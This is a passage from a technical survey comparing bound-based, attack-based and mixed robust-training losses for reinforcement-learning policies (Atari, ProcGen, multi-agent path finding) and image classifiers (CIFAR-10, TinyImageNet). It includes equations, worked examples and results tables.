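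Wu and Vorobeychik rank policies by the clean score plus the average of the three attacked scores. By that measure, the hybrids' lead almost disappears when they are compared with the best single run instead of the median. In BankHeist, the hybrid gets 2,237 and the best attack-based run 2,230. In RoadRunner, the hybrid gets 77,650 and the best bound-based run 77,035. That bound-based run scored 45,320 on clean observations and at both 5/255 and 10/255, and it scored lower than the hybrid only at 15/255.

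The attack-based curricula also used bounds, since they started from RADIAL-trained networks. So the Atari results mostly compare switching from bounds to attacks early with switching late. They cannot show how a late switch compares with a carefully run attack-based curriculum that never used bounds.

### Pong and Freeway

In the other two games, Wu and Vorobeychik could not continue training from the bound-trained policy. They attribute the failure in Pong to near-zero gradients. This explanation seems incomplete, because RoadRunner's bound-trained policy was just as unresponsive to PGD and its hybrid still improved. In both games, FGSM from a single random start could do serious damage at large enough budgets, so some harmful perturbations were available for training. They do not report trying RoadRunner's small learning rate in Pong.

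For Freeway, they suggest that the bound-trained policy had already reached the limit of what their attack-based training can achieve. This fits the scores at 15/255 and 20/255, where bounds alone gave 25.9 and 21.2, and the attack-based curriculum that skips budgets gave 25.9 and 20.8. If both losses lead to the same level, adding attack-based training to a bound-trained policy would improve it little.

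The hybrid was hardly needed in Pong, where the attack-based curricula already scored at least 20.9 out of 21 at 25/255. The failures matter more because they show that the method depends on the bound stage producing a network that training against attacks can still improve. In half of the games, the bound stage did not produce one.

### A bound-based start for PPO

In another experiment, Wu and Vorobeychik came closer to isolating the effect of the starting point by training PPO policies on two ProcGen games, FruitBot and Jumper, with the attack-based curriculum that skips budgets. One set of runs began from an ordinary PPO policy and the other from a RADIAL policy.

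The attack-based loss needs a different form here because PPO has no Q-values. For FruitBot, the attack uses the scores $z$ that the network turns into action probabilities:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \text{softmax}\big(z(s+\delta)\big)\cdot z(s+\delta).$$

Both factors come from the perturbed observation, so the attack can lower the objective without changing the policy. Suppose two actions have clean scores of 2 and 0, and a perturbation lowers both by 1. The objective falls by 1, but the probability of the first action stays at 88%.

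Training then builds two mixed policies. One combines the perturbed score of the action taken with the clean scores of the others, and the other does the reverse. In the example, they give the first action probabilities of 73% and 95%. Training uses whichever policy gives the higher loss. Wu and Vorobeychik describe the result as a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but there may be no perturbation that produces either mixed policy, so the loss can exceed the true worst case. Like RADIAL's intervals, this loss can penalise the network for changes that no attacker could cause.

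The table shows average rewards for the median run of three, first on the 200 training levels and then on the full range of levels. The test attack was 30-step PGD, run over 1,000 episodes. The curriculum's target was 20/255 for FruitBot and 40/255 for Jumper.

| Game | Starting policy | Clean | 10/255 | 20/255 | 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | Ordinary PPO | 32.1 / 28.8 | 30.0 / 27.6 | 24.2 / 21.6 | – |
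| | RADIAL-PPO | 31.4 / 27.0 | 30.8 / 26.3 | 20.2 / 17.9 | – |
| Jumper | Ordinary PPO | 8.7 / 4.6 | 8.2 / 4.6 | 8.4 / 4.7 | 7.8 / 4.4 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 8.1 / 4.4 | 8.3 / 4.3 | 8.4 / 4.1 | 6.9 / 3.9 |

Starting from bound-based training slightly hurt performance. The runs that started from RADIAL did a little better at 10/255 on the training levels, but worse on clean observations and at the largest budgets. When clean and attacked rewards are combined into one score, all three runs that started from ordinary PPO beat all three that started from RADIAL in both games, even though the RADIAL runs also had the benefit of RADIAL's earlier training.

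Wu and Vorobeychik attribute the difference in Jumper to the RADIAL policy itself. Its clean reward was lower than ordinary PPO's, and under attacks of size 20/255 it earned 2.5 on the training levels, compared with 3.6 for PPO. RADIAL had been trained with a small perturbation budget, which did not make it robust to attacks of that size. The policy therefore lacked both the clean performance and the robustness that could have made it a useful warm start.

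How much the curriculum helps also varies by game. In FruitBot, a policy trained on attacks in a single run at a fixed budget of 20/255 scored 24.4 at that budget on the training levels, about the same as the best curriculum policy. In Jumper, the best fixed-budget policy scored 3.5 at 40/255, roughly half the score of the curriculum policies from either starting point.

These results don't directly contradict those from the Atari hybrids. The PPO runs switched early, after RADIAL's ordinary training, whereas the Atari hybrids switched after a long bound-based curriculum. Wu and Vorobeychik did not run such a curriculum for PPO because it does not work in Jumper. RADIAL also uses a different loss for PPO, a true upper bound instead of the overlap penalty that worked well for DQN. The evidence for starting with a bound-based loss is therefore limited to DQN with a late switch.

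### Learned adversaries with a regulariser

A single update can also combine bounds and attacks, because they act on different parts of training. An adversary that attacks during play changes the episodes the policy learns from, while a bound-based regulariser adds a penalty to the loss.

In Zhang and colleagues' grid world, an attacker defeats even a perfect policy stored as a lookup table, which is a reason to expect a regulariser and a learned adversary to complement each other. The regulariser smooths the network but does not make the policy's plan more cautious. Training against the adversary pushes the policy towards a more cautious plan, because the adversary exploits whichever mistakes lose the most reward over an episode. Zhang and colleagues think fragile networks are the main problem in Atari games, which would explain why older attempts to train on attacked frames did poorly there.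 In robot tasks, which have far fewer inputs, the policy's plan can matter as much as the network's fragility.

The ATLA results on Ant fit this account. With an LSTM but no regulariser, the policy's lowest return across six attacks was 716, and with the regulariser added it earned 3,765 against adversaries that learn perturbations directly. The gain on Hopper was much smaller. Part of each difference could come from how the policies were tested, because the figures without the regulariser are minimums over several attacks.

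The improvement did not extend to PA-AD, which cut the regularised policy's return on Ant to 220. On Ant, the regulariser gave little protection against an adversary not used in training, although it was meant to protect against every kind of small perturbation.

It is also unclear whether this combination is a hybrid of bounds and attacks, because that depends on which solver the regulariser used. Convex relaxation would train the policy on both attacks and provable bounds, whereas a gradient method would use attacks both during play and inside the loss. The gain on Ant therefore supports pairing a learned adversary with a smoothness penalty, but it is not evidence that bounds in particular help.

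The regulariser itself requires no extra play, so the gain need not come from more experience. But it adds a coefficient to tune, which gives the combined method more chances to get a good result.

The results for PA-ATLA, the version of ATLA that trains against PA-AD, provide even less evidence about the effect of combining the two kinds of loss. Sun and colleagues compared it with ATLA policies that already had the regulariser, so their results mainly measure the change of adversary. In the 2026 re-test, Andam and colleagues left the regulariser out of both methods, but their policies also had no memory and faced many more attackers, so comparing their results with the earlier figures cannot isolate the regulariser's contribution.

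WocaR-RL comes closer to combining bounds and attacks in one training target. It uses output bounds to determine which actions an attacker might cause, and gradient descent to look for the worst of them. But this search is over actions rather than perturbed observations, so it is not an attack in the usual sense.

### Attacks, a regulariser and smoothing in path finding

A more recent paper, *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026), combines several kinds of robust training for a team of agents. It trains four agents to reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid without blocking one another. All four use the same PPO policy, and each sees only a small window around itself. If an attack makes one agent turn the wrong way, that agent can block the others and stop the whole team.

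The basic version, Adv-PPO, makes three changes to the loss. It replaces part of each training batch with observations perturbed by FGSM or PGD. It adds the state-adversarial regulariser, solved with PGD, which stays at zero early in training and then rises gradually. It also adds a less compute-intensive penalty on how much the policy's action probabilities change under random noise.

The attacks on the training batch target a frozen copy of an ordinary policy instead of the policy in training. In early experiments, Ahmed let the attack follow the current policy, which quickly became almost deterministic. Freezing the target avoids this, but perturbations computed against a frozen policy may be far from the worst ones for the current policy. The regulariser partly compensates because it searches for perturbations that affect the current policy.

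A second stage, which Ahmed calls Adv-PPO+MACER, fine-tunes the best Adv-PPO policy with a loss based on randomised smoothing. Smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the observation many times and takes the action the policy chooses most often. If that action comes up with probability $p_A$, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can change the smoothed choice. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p_A=0.9$, for example, the radius is 0.32. The added loss pushes $R$ above a target, so the policy learns to keep the same action under noise.

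This certified radius does not cover the attacks in the test. Each agent's observation has 75 numbers (three layers of a 5-by-5 window), and the largest attacks can change each number by 0.2. Such a perturbation has a length of about 1.7, more than five times the radius in the example. The guarantee also applies to the noisy, smoothed policy, not the ordinary one the agents use, so Ahmed treats it only as a check on smoothness.

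The training recipe is mostly attack-based. Ahmed considered interval bound propagation but rejected it as too loose for networks of this size. Smoothing introduces a guarantee into training, but no part of the loss comes from provable bounds on the policy's outputs under perturbations within the attack budget.

With an ordinary PPO policy, 95.8% of agents reached their goals on clean observations, but only 2.5% did under the most damaging attack setting. Adv-PPO raised the success rate under that attack to 59.2%, and the smoothing stage raised it to 77.5%, with a spread of 6 percentage points across three fine-tuning runs. Success on clean observations stayed within about one percentage point of the ordinary policy's rate.

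The smoothing stage looks much less effective on average, improving mean success over all 21 attack settings by 2.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 4.9). It involved additional training and a slightly stronger incentive to explore, so the comparison with Adv-PPO does not isolate the effect of the smoothing loss. All three fine-tuning runs began from the strongest Adv-PPO policy, so their spread does not measure how much the first stage varies. How the loss enters training clearly matters, because the same loss ruined clean success when Ahmed applied it afterwards, by training a copy of the finished policy.

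The choice of checkpoint also contributed to the first stage's result. Ahmed tested the policy at intervals during training with FGSM and PGD attacks at 0.1 and 0.2, and kept the checkpoint with the highest average success. Choosing by clean success usually gave an earlier, more fragile checkpoint. Some of the released policy's robustness therefore comes from selecting it with the same kinds of attack used in the final test.

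This task is also unusually easy to defend because every number in a clean observation is either 0 or 1, and FGSM and PGD can shift it by at most 0.2. Rounding each number to the nearest whole number would remove these perturbations completely, without any robust training. Ahmed excludes such preprocessing to study the training loss alone. Rounding would not work on a game screen, where a pixel can take any of 256 values.

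## Losses that mix bounds and attacks in image classification

Wu and Vorobeychik's hybrids used bounds first and attacks later, so each update's adversarial loss came from only one of the two. Researchers who train image classifiers have much more systematically studied losses that combine both in every update. They mostly judge these losses by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network provably classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget.

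### One coefficient from attack to bound

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if a single mixing coefficient $\alpha$ moves it all the way from the attack-based loss to the bound-based one. The loss must rise continuously with $\alpha$ and satisfy

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}\le\mathcal{L}_\alpha\le\mathcal{L}_{\text{bound}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_0=\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_1=\mathcal{L}_{\text{bound}}.$$

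The worst-case loss lies between the same two limits, so for each image there is a value of $\alpha$ that makes the mixed loss equal the worst-case loss. That value varies from image to image, and nobody knows it in advance.

De Palma and colleagues built three such losses. Let $z$ be the list of gaps between the network's score for the correct class and its score for each wrong class. An attack gives the gaps $z_{\text{attack}}$, and IBP gives their lower limits $\underline z$. If $\ell(z)$ is the cross-entropy loss for a list of gaps, the three losses are

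$$\begin{aligned}
\text{CC-IBP:}\quad &\ell\big((1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,\underline z\big),\\
\text{MTL-IBP:}\quad &(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bound}},\\
\text{Exp-IBP:}\quad &\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{bound}}^{\,\alpha}.
\end{aligned}$$

CC-IBP mixes the outputs and then computes one loss, MTL-IBP averages the two losses, and Exp-IBP averages their logarithms.

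Suppose the attack-based loss is 0.2, the bound-based loss is 5 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. MTL-IBP gives $0.9\times0.2+0.1\times5=0.68$, and Exp-IBP gives $0.2^{0.9}\times5^{0.1}\approx0.28$. CC-IBP mixes the gaps before computing the loss. With only two classes, the gaps for these losses are 1.51 and −4.99, so the mixed gap is 0.86 and the loss is 0.35.

The same $\alpha$ therefore weights the bound very differently in each loss. In MTL-IBP, the bound-based loss contributes 0.50 of the total 0.68, so reducing it by 1% reduces the total by 0.74%. In Exp-IBP, the same reduction lowers the total by only about 0.1%, however large the bound-based loss is. CC-IBP also gives little weight to the bound for a wrong class that stays far behind under attack, because the large positive gap offsets the bad limit.

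### SABR: a small box around the attack

SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, bounds the outputs over a smaller region instead of averaging two losses. It runs an attack, places a small box around the perturbed image and uses IBP to compute the bounds over that box. The box extends $\lambda\epsilon$ from its centre in each direction, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If the attack moves a pixel by the full budget $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ is 0.1, SABR shifts the centre back to $0.9\epsilon$ to keep the box within the budget. The box then covers perturbations of that pixel from $0.8\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$.

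SABR is attack-based training at $\lambda=0$, where the box is a single point, and IBP training at $\lambda=1$, where the box covers the whole budget. De Palma and colleagues prove that SABR is expressive, with $\lambda$ as its mixing coefficient.

The two small networks used earlier to compare failures show how SABR differs from the averaged losses. In the safe network, the true lowest gap is 0.5 and IBP's lower limit over the full budget is −0.5. SABR bounds only a box from −0.1 to 0.1 around the attack's point, $x=0$. The lower limit there is 0.3, which removes most of the false alarm.

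In the fragile network, the attack also stays at $x=0$. Unless $\lambda$ is above 0.5, the network is flat over SABR's small box, so SABR misses the flaw near $x=1$. IBP over the full budget captures the flaw exactly, so the other three losses penalize it at any $\alpha$ above zero. SABR therefore depends more than the others on the attack finding the right region.

### Gains over bounds alone

The table gives standard accuracy on clean images, then certified accuracy, both in per cent. The mixed-loss results come from De Palma and colleagues, who compared them with the best published results for IBP and SABR. CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs in 10 classes, and TinyImageNet has somewhat larger ones in 200 classes. ImageNet64 is a lower-resolution version of ImageNet.

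| Dataset and budget | IBP | SABR | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.1 / 56.2 | 79.9 / 63.3 | 80.1 / 63.8 | 80.1 / 63.2 | 80.6 / 61.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.9 / 35.0 | 52.4 / 35.1 | 53.7 / 35.3 | 53.4 / 35.4 | 54.0 / 35.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.4 / 19.9 | 29.0 / 21.4 | 38.6 / 26.4 | 37.6 / 26.1 | 38.7 / 26.2 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 16.0 / 6.1 | – | 19.6 / 11.9 | 20.2 / 12.1 | 22.7 / 13.3 |

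At the smallest perturbation budgets, mixing greatly improved both clean and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-IBP beat IBP by 12 points on clean accuracy and nearly 8 on certified accuracy. At 8/255, the mixed losses gained about 5 points in clean accuracy and almost nothing in certified accuracy. SortNet, a specialised network design, reached 40.4% certified accuracy at that budget, so architecture mattered more there than the choice of loss.

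The exact form of the mixture seems to matter little. SABR is far behind on TinyImageNet in the table, but when De Palma and colleagues tuned it themselves, it did about as well as their own three losses.

Training details can matter more than the loss formula. An earlier study averaged the two losses with $\alpha=0.5$ in a more complicated layer-by-layer procedure, and its network reached 26.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, as verified with IBP. MTL-IBP uses the same average and reached 34.6% with the same $\alpha$ and the same check. De Palma and colleagues attribute the difference partly to better initial weights and an extra regulariser, both of which keep the intervals narrow early in training.

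### The best mixture depends on the budget

Standard accuracy fell steadily as $\alpha$ increased. Certified accuracy, measured with branch and bound, could rise at first and then fall. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best trade-offs came at an $\alpha$ of about 0.01 for CC-IBP, between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, and very close to 0.1 for Exp-IBP. At 8/255, all three did best near 0.5.

The bound-based loss still matters at an $\alpha$ of 0.01 because it is often much larger than the attack-based one. If the two losses are 5 and 0.2, for example, the bound supplies a fifth of MTL-IBP's total. De Palma and colleagues link the larger $\alpha$ values at 8/255 to verification. Branch and bound can make up for loose bounds after training at small perturbation budgets, but it is less effective at large ones, so training has to narrow the intervals more.

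De Palma and colleagues tested whether mixed losses succeed because they come closer to the true worst-case loss than a bound or an attack alone does. On CIFAR-10 images held out from training, they ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on each gap to get a much tighter upper bound on the worst-case loss, then measured how far each mixed loss was from it. The networks with the best balance of clean and robust performance were not the ones whose training loss was closest to this bound. At 2/255 their training loss was too high, and at 8/255 it was too low.

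The result at 2/255 is more certain than the one at 8/255. Branch and bound can overestimate the worst-case loss but not underestimate it, so a training loss above its figure is certainly above the true worst case. At 8/255, a training loss below that figure could still be close to the true worst case. Even so, the finding fits BARPO's results in robot control, where a weaker adversary trained more robust policies than the strongest one did.

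### A fairer test in 2026

Comparisons like these depend on how much standard accuracy each researcher chose to give up for certified accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, August 2026) replaced the single result per method with a Pareto front, the set of results for which neither accuracy can improve without the other getting worse. An automatic search tried 300 settings for each method on each benchmark, varying the learning rate, training schedule, attack strength and training budget as well as the mixing coefficient.

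The table gives standard and certified accuracy for one point on each front. Kaulen and colleagues list two points per method to compare with earlier papers, and the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
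| SABR | 80.2 / 64.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

Mixing still helped at small budgets. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was 8.5 points higher than that of CROWN-IBP, the better of the two older methods, and its clean accuracy was 9 points higher. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, its lead over CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy was only 3.6 points, because tuning had greatly improved CROWN-IBP. At these budgets, SABR tended to have the best clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the best certified accuracy.

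At a budget of 8/255, the differences were small everywhere, and all four methods had points on the combined front. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, the results were also nearly identical, with a certified accuracy of 94.0% for IBP and 93.7% for MTL-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that IBP-based training has made little progress at larger budgets since it began.

The IBP and CROWN-IBP runs combined a bound-based loss with the ordinary loss on clean images. Kaulen and colleagues found that giving this clean loss more weight, for longer, was one of the main reasons the older methods improved. The comparison is therefore between adding attacked images to a bound-based loss and adding clean images to it, and at 8/255 clean images worked about as well. RADIAL also adds a clean loss to its bound-based one, so its policies may already have some of the benefit that mixing brings to classifiers.

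The search also showed how easily tuning inflates results. Researchers commonly choose their settings on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same for comparability. When they instead chose settings on a held-out fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, every front at 2/255 was worse, though some of that drop may come from training on fewer images. Repeating runs with three random seeds gave standard deviations of up to half a point, so smaller differences between methods mean little.

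### Learning from an attack-trained teacher

Another recent method changes the attack-based half of the mixture. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, first train a "teacher" network on PGD attacks. They then train a "student" with the same architecture to give, on an attacked image, the class probabilities that the teacher gives on the clean one. Their loss, AD-CERT, is

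$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x+\delta)\big)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bound}}.$$

The first term has the same gradients as attack-based training in which the teacher's probabilities replace the correct label. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap between the correct class's score and the others grows, but with a teacher the best gap is finite. If the teacher gives one class 80% and another 10%, the best gap between the student's scores for them is $\log 8\approx2.1$. Melis and colleagues suggest that this finite target makes the attack-based part smoother and easier to combine with a bound.

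AD-CERT certified 65.1% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 35.8% at 8/255, and 28.2% of TinyImageNet images at 1/255. Melis and colleagues report that these results beat all earlier methods for ReLU networks. But they compared AD-CERT with the published results for MTL-IBP, not with Kaulen and colleagues' retuned version, which reached 30.7% on TinyImageNet at almost the same standard accuracy and came within about half a point of AD-CERT on CIFAR-10. The teacher may still help, but testing this would require tuning both methods equally.

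A similar weakness affects the comparison with CC-DIST, another distillation method, which trains the student to match the teacher's internal features instead of its class probabilities. With the same teacher and settings, AD-CERT certified 65.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and CC-DIST certified 59.8%. But CC-DIST's developer had reported 64.6% for it, so most of the gap probably comes from a teacher or settings that did not suit CC-DIST.

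Comparing the students with their teachers also shows how certifiability affects accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the teacher classified 73.6% of clean images correctly and 42.0% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images it tried. The student classified 53.7% of clean images correctly and 36.7% under AutoAttack, with 35.8% certified. Making the network certifiable thus lowered accuracy by about 20 points on clean images and 5 points under attack. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, by contrast, the student was slightly more robust than its teacher.

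### Do mixed losses stop real attacks?

A policy's performance under actual attack matters more than its certified accuracy. In their 2024 study, De Palma, Durand and colleagues therefore tuned mixed losses for accuracy under AutoAttack instead of for certification. They also tested whether the bound prevents catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks loses its robustness to PGD.

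On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network trained on plain FGSM collapsed about halfway through training at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and by the third pass through the data at 24/255. Adding a bound through either MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP prevented the collapse at both budgets. With the stronger one-step attack N-FGSM, the mixed losses produced more robust networks at 24/255 than five-step PGD training did, and took less time. The same settings greatly reduced robustness at 12/255, although tuning the coefficient for that budget would have made the drop smaller.

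The results were worse on harder data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the bound again prevented collapse at 20/255 and above, but it made the 18-layer networks much less robust at smaller budgets. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, adding a bound through MTL-IBP made N-FGSM collapse at 12/255, which it did not do alone.

De Palma, Durand and colleagues attribute this to MTL-IBP's sensitivity in deep networks. Interval widths multiply from layer to layer, and the 18-layer network's bound-based loss at the start of training was more than ten billion times that of a 7-layer one. If the attack-based loss is 0.2, the bound-based loss is ten billion and $\alpha$ is 0.1, MTL-IBP gives about one billion and Exp-IBP gives 2.3. An $\alpha$ small enough to keep the MTL-IBP loss manageable at the start of training gives the bound almost no weight once the intervals have narrowed.

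They also propose a cheaper penalty, ForwAbs, which adds up the widths the output intervals would have if no ReLU ever cut anything off:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}+\lambda\,\mathbf{1}^{\!\top}|W_n|\cdots|W_2|\,|W_1|\,(2\epsilon\mathbf{1}).$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Computing the penalty takes one pass through the network instead of IBP's two. ForwAbs also prevented catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 and slightly improved robustness on SVHN.

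In smaller networks with longer training, the best mixture again depended on the budget. On CIFAR-10, Exp-IBP training produced more robust networks on average than five-step PGD training at 8/255, 16/255 and 24/255. The table gives accuracy (%) under AutoAttack for 7-layer networks trained on bounds alone or attacks alone.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
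|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 29.4 | 21.7 | 16.7 | 3.8 |
| 10-step PGD | 40.1 | 21.1 | 15.1 | 6.2 |
| 5-step PGD | 37.3 | 18.2 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| N-FGSM | 37.8 | 7.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Training on bounds alone did much worse than training on attacks at 8/255, about as well as ten-step PGD at 16/255, and slightly better at 24/255. Giving every CIFAR-10 image the same label would score 10%, however, so none of these networks was useful at the largest budget. On CIFAR-100, training on multi-step attacks worked best.

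In image classifiers, both the certification results and the tests against attacks favour giving the bound more weight as the budget grows. Wu and Vorobeychik's hybrids did the reverse, training policies on bounds at small budgets and on attacks at large ones. These results need not conflict, because bound-based training made the policies collapse at large budgets, and a policy's collapse ruins the data it learns from. But the classifier results suggest that it is also worth trying to keep some weight on the bound in the last phases instead of dropping it completely.

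### The same mixture for a Q-network

The following loss is an illustration of how MTL-IBP could carry over to a DQN, not a method with published results. The bound-based half, $P_{\text{bound}}$, is RADIAL's overlap penalty, unchanged. The attack-based half has the same form, but the estimates on one attacked observation replace the ends of the intervals:

$$P_{\text{attack}}=\sum_y Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\,\max\big(0,\ Q(s+\delta,y)-Q(s+\delta,a)+\tfrac12Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\big).$$

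The full loss adds the ordinary DQN loss on clean observations:

$$\mathcal{L}_\alpha=\kappa\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DQN}}+(1-\kappa)\big[(1-\alpha)P_{\text{attack}}+\alpha P_{\text{bound}}\big].$$

No attack can raise the second action's estimate above its upper limit or push the first action's below its lower limit, so $P_{\text{attack}}$ never exceeds $P_{\text{bound}}$. The mixture in square brackets is therefore expressive in De Palma and colleagues' sense, for the penalty rather than the DQN loss. This inequality also holds if the network bounds only the advantages, as RADIAL's does, because subtracting one action's estimate from another's cancels the state value.

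For example, suppose the action taken has a clean estimate of 2.0 and the only other action has 1.0, so $Q_{\text{diff}}$ is 1. An attack moves the estimates to 1.7 and 1.4, which gives a penalty of $-0.3+0.5=0.2$. IBP gives a lower limit of 1.2 for the first action and an upper limit of 1.9 for the second, so the bound-based penalty is $0.7+0.5=1.2$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the mixed penalty is $0.18+0.12=0.30$.

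Exp-IBP's formula would need a change here. Cross-entropy is always above zero, but the overlap penalty is zero whenever the attack fails to bring the two actions close enough. The product of the two penalties would then be zero whatever the bound, so the bound would not affect the loss even when obfuscated gradients had caused the attack to fail. Adding a small constant to both penalties would avoid this.

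Using the same form in both halves of the loss would also give a cleaner experiment than Wu and Vorobeychik's, because changing $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 would change only the source of the perturbed values.

### What differs in reinforcement learning

An image's correct label stays the same throughout training, but the mixed Q-network loss uses the network's own changing estimates to set which action should keep the highest value and by what margin. If the network ranks a bad action first, both halves of the penalty make that ranking more stable, which may slow its correction. RADIAL reduces this risk by starting from a trained DQN. A fixed teacher like AD-CERT's would give a steadier target, but the student might copy the teacher's mistakes.

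The policy also determines its own training data. If too large an $\alpha$ makes a classifier insensitive to its input, reducing $\alpha$ can repair it because the classifier still trains on the same images. An insensitive policy plays badly and fills its replay buffer with bad play, so it may no longer visit the states it needs to learn from. A constant $\alpha$, which De Palma and colleagues recommend for classifiers, is riskier for policies because intervals widen as a curriculum raises the budget, which increases the bound's share of the loss.

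Errors also build up over an episode. A classifier with 65% certified accuracy is useful because each image is a separate case, whereas a policy can fail completely at a few critical moments. The $\alpha$ that gives a classifier the best balance may therefore be wrong for a policy.

Finding the right setting would also take longer. Wu and Vorobeychik's Atari policies needed 12 hours per run. At that rate, Kaulen and colleagues' 300 runs per method would take about 150 days on one graphics card, and testing five values of $\alpha$ with three random seeds each would take about a week per game.
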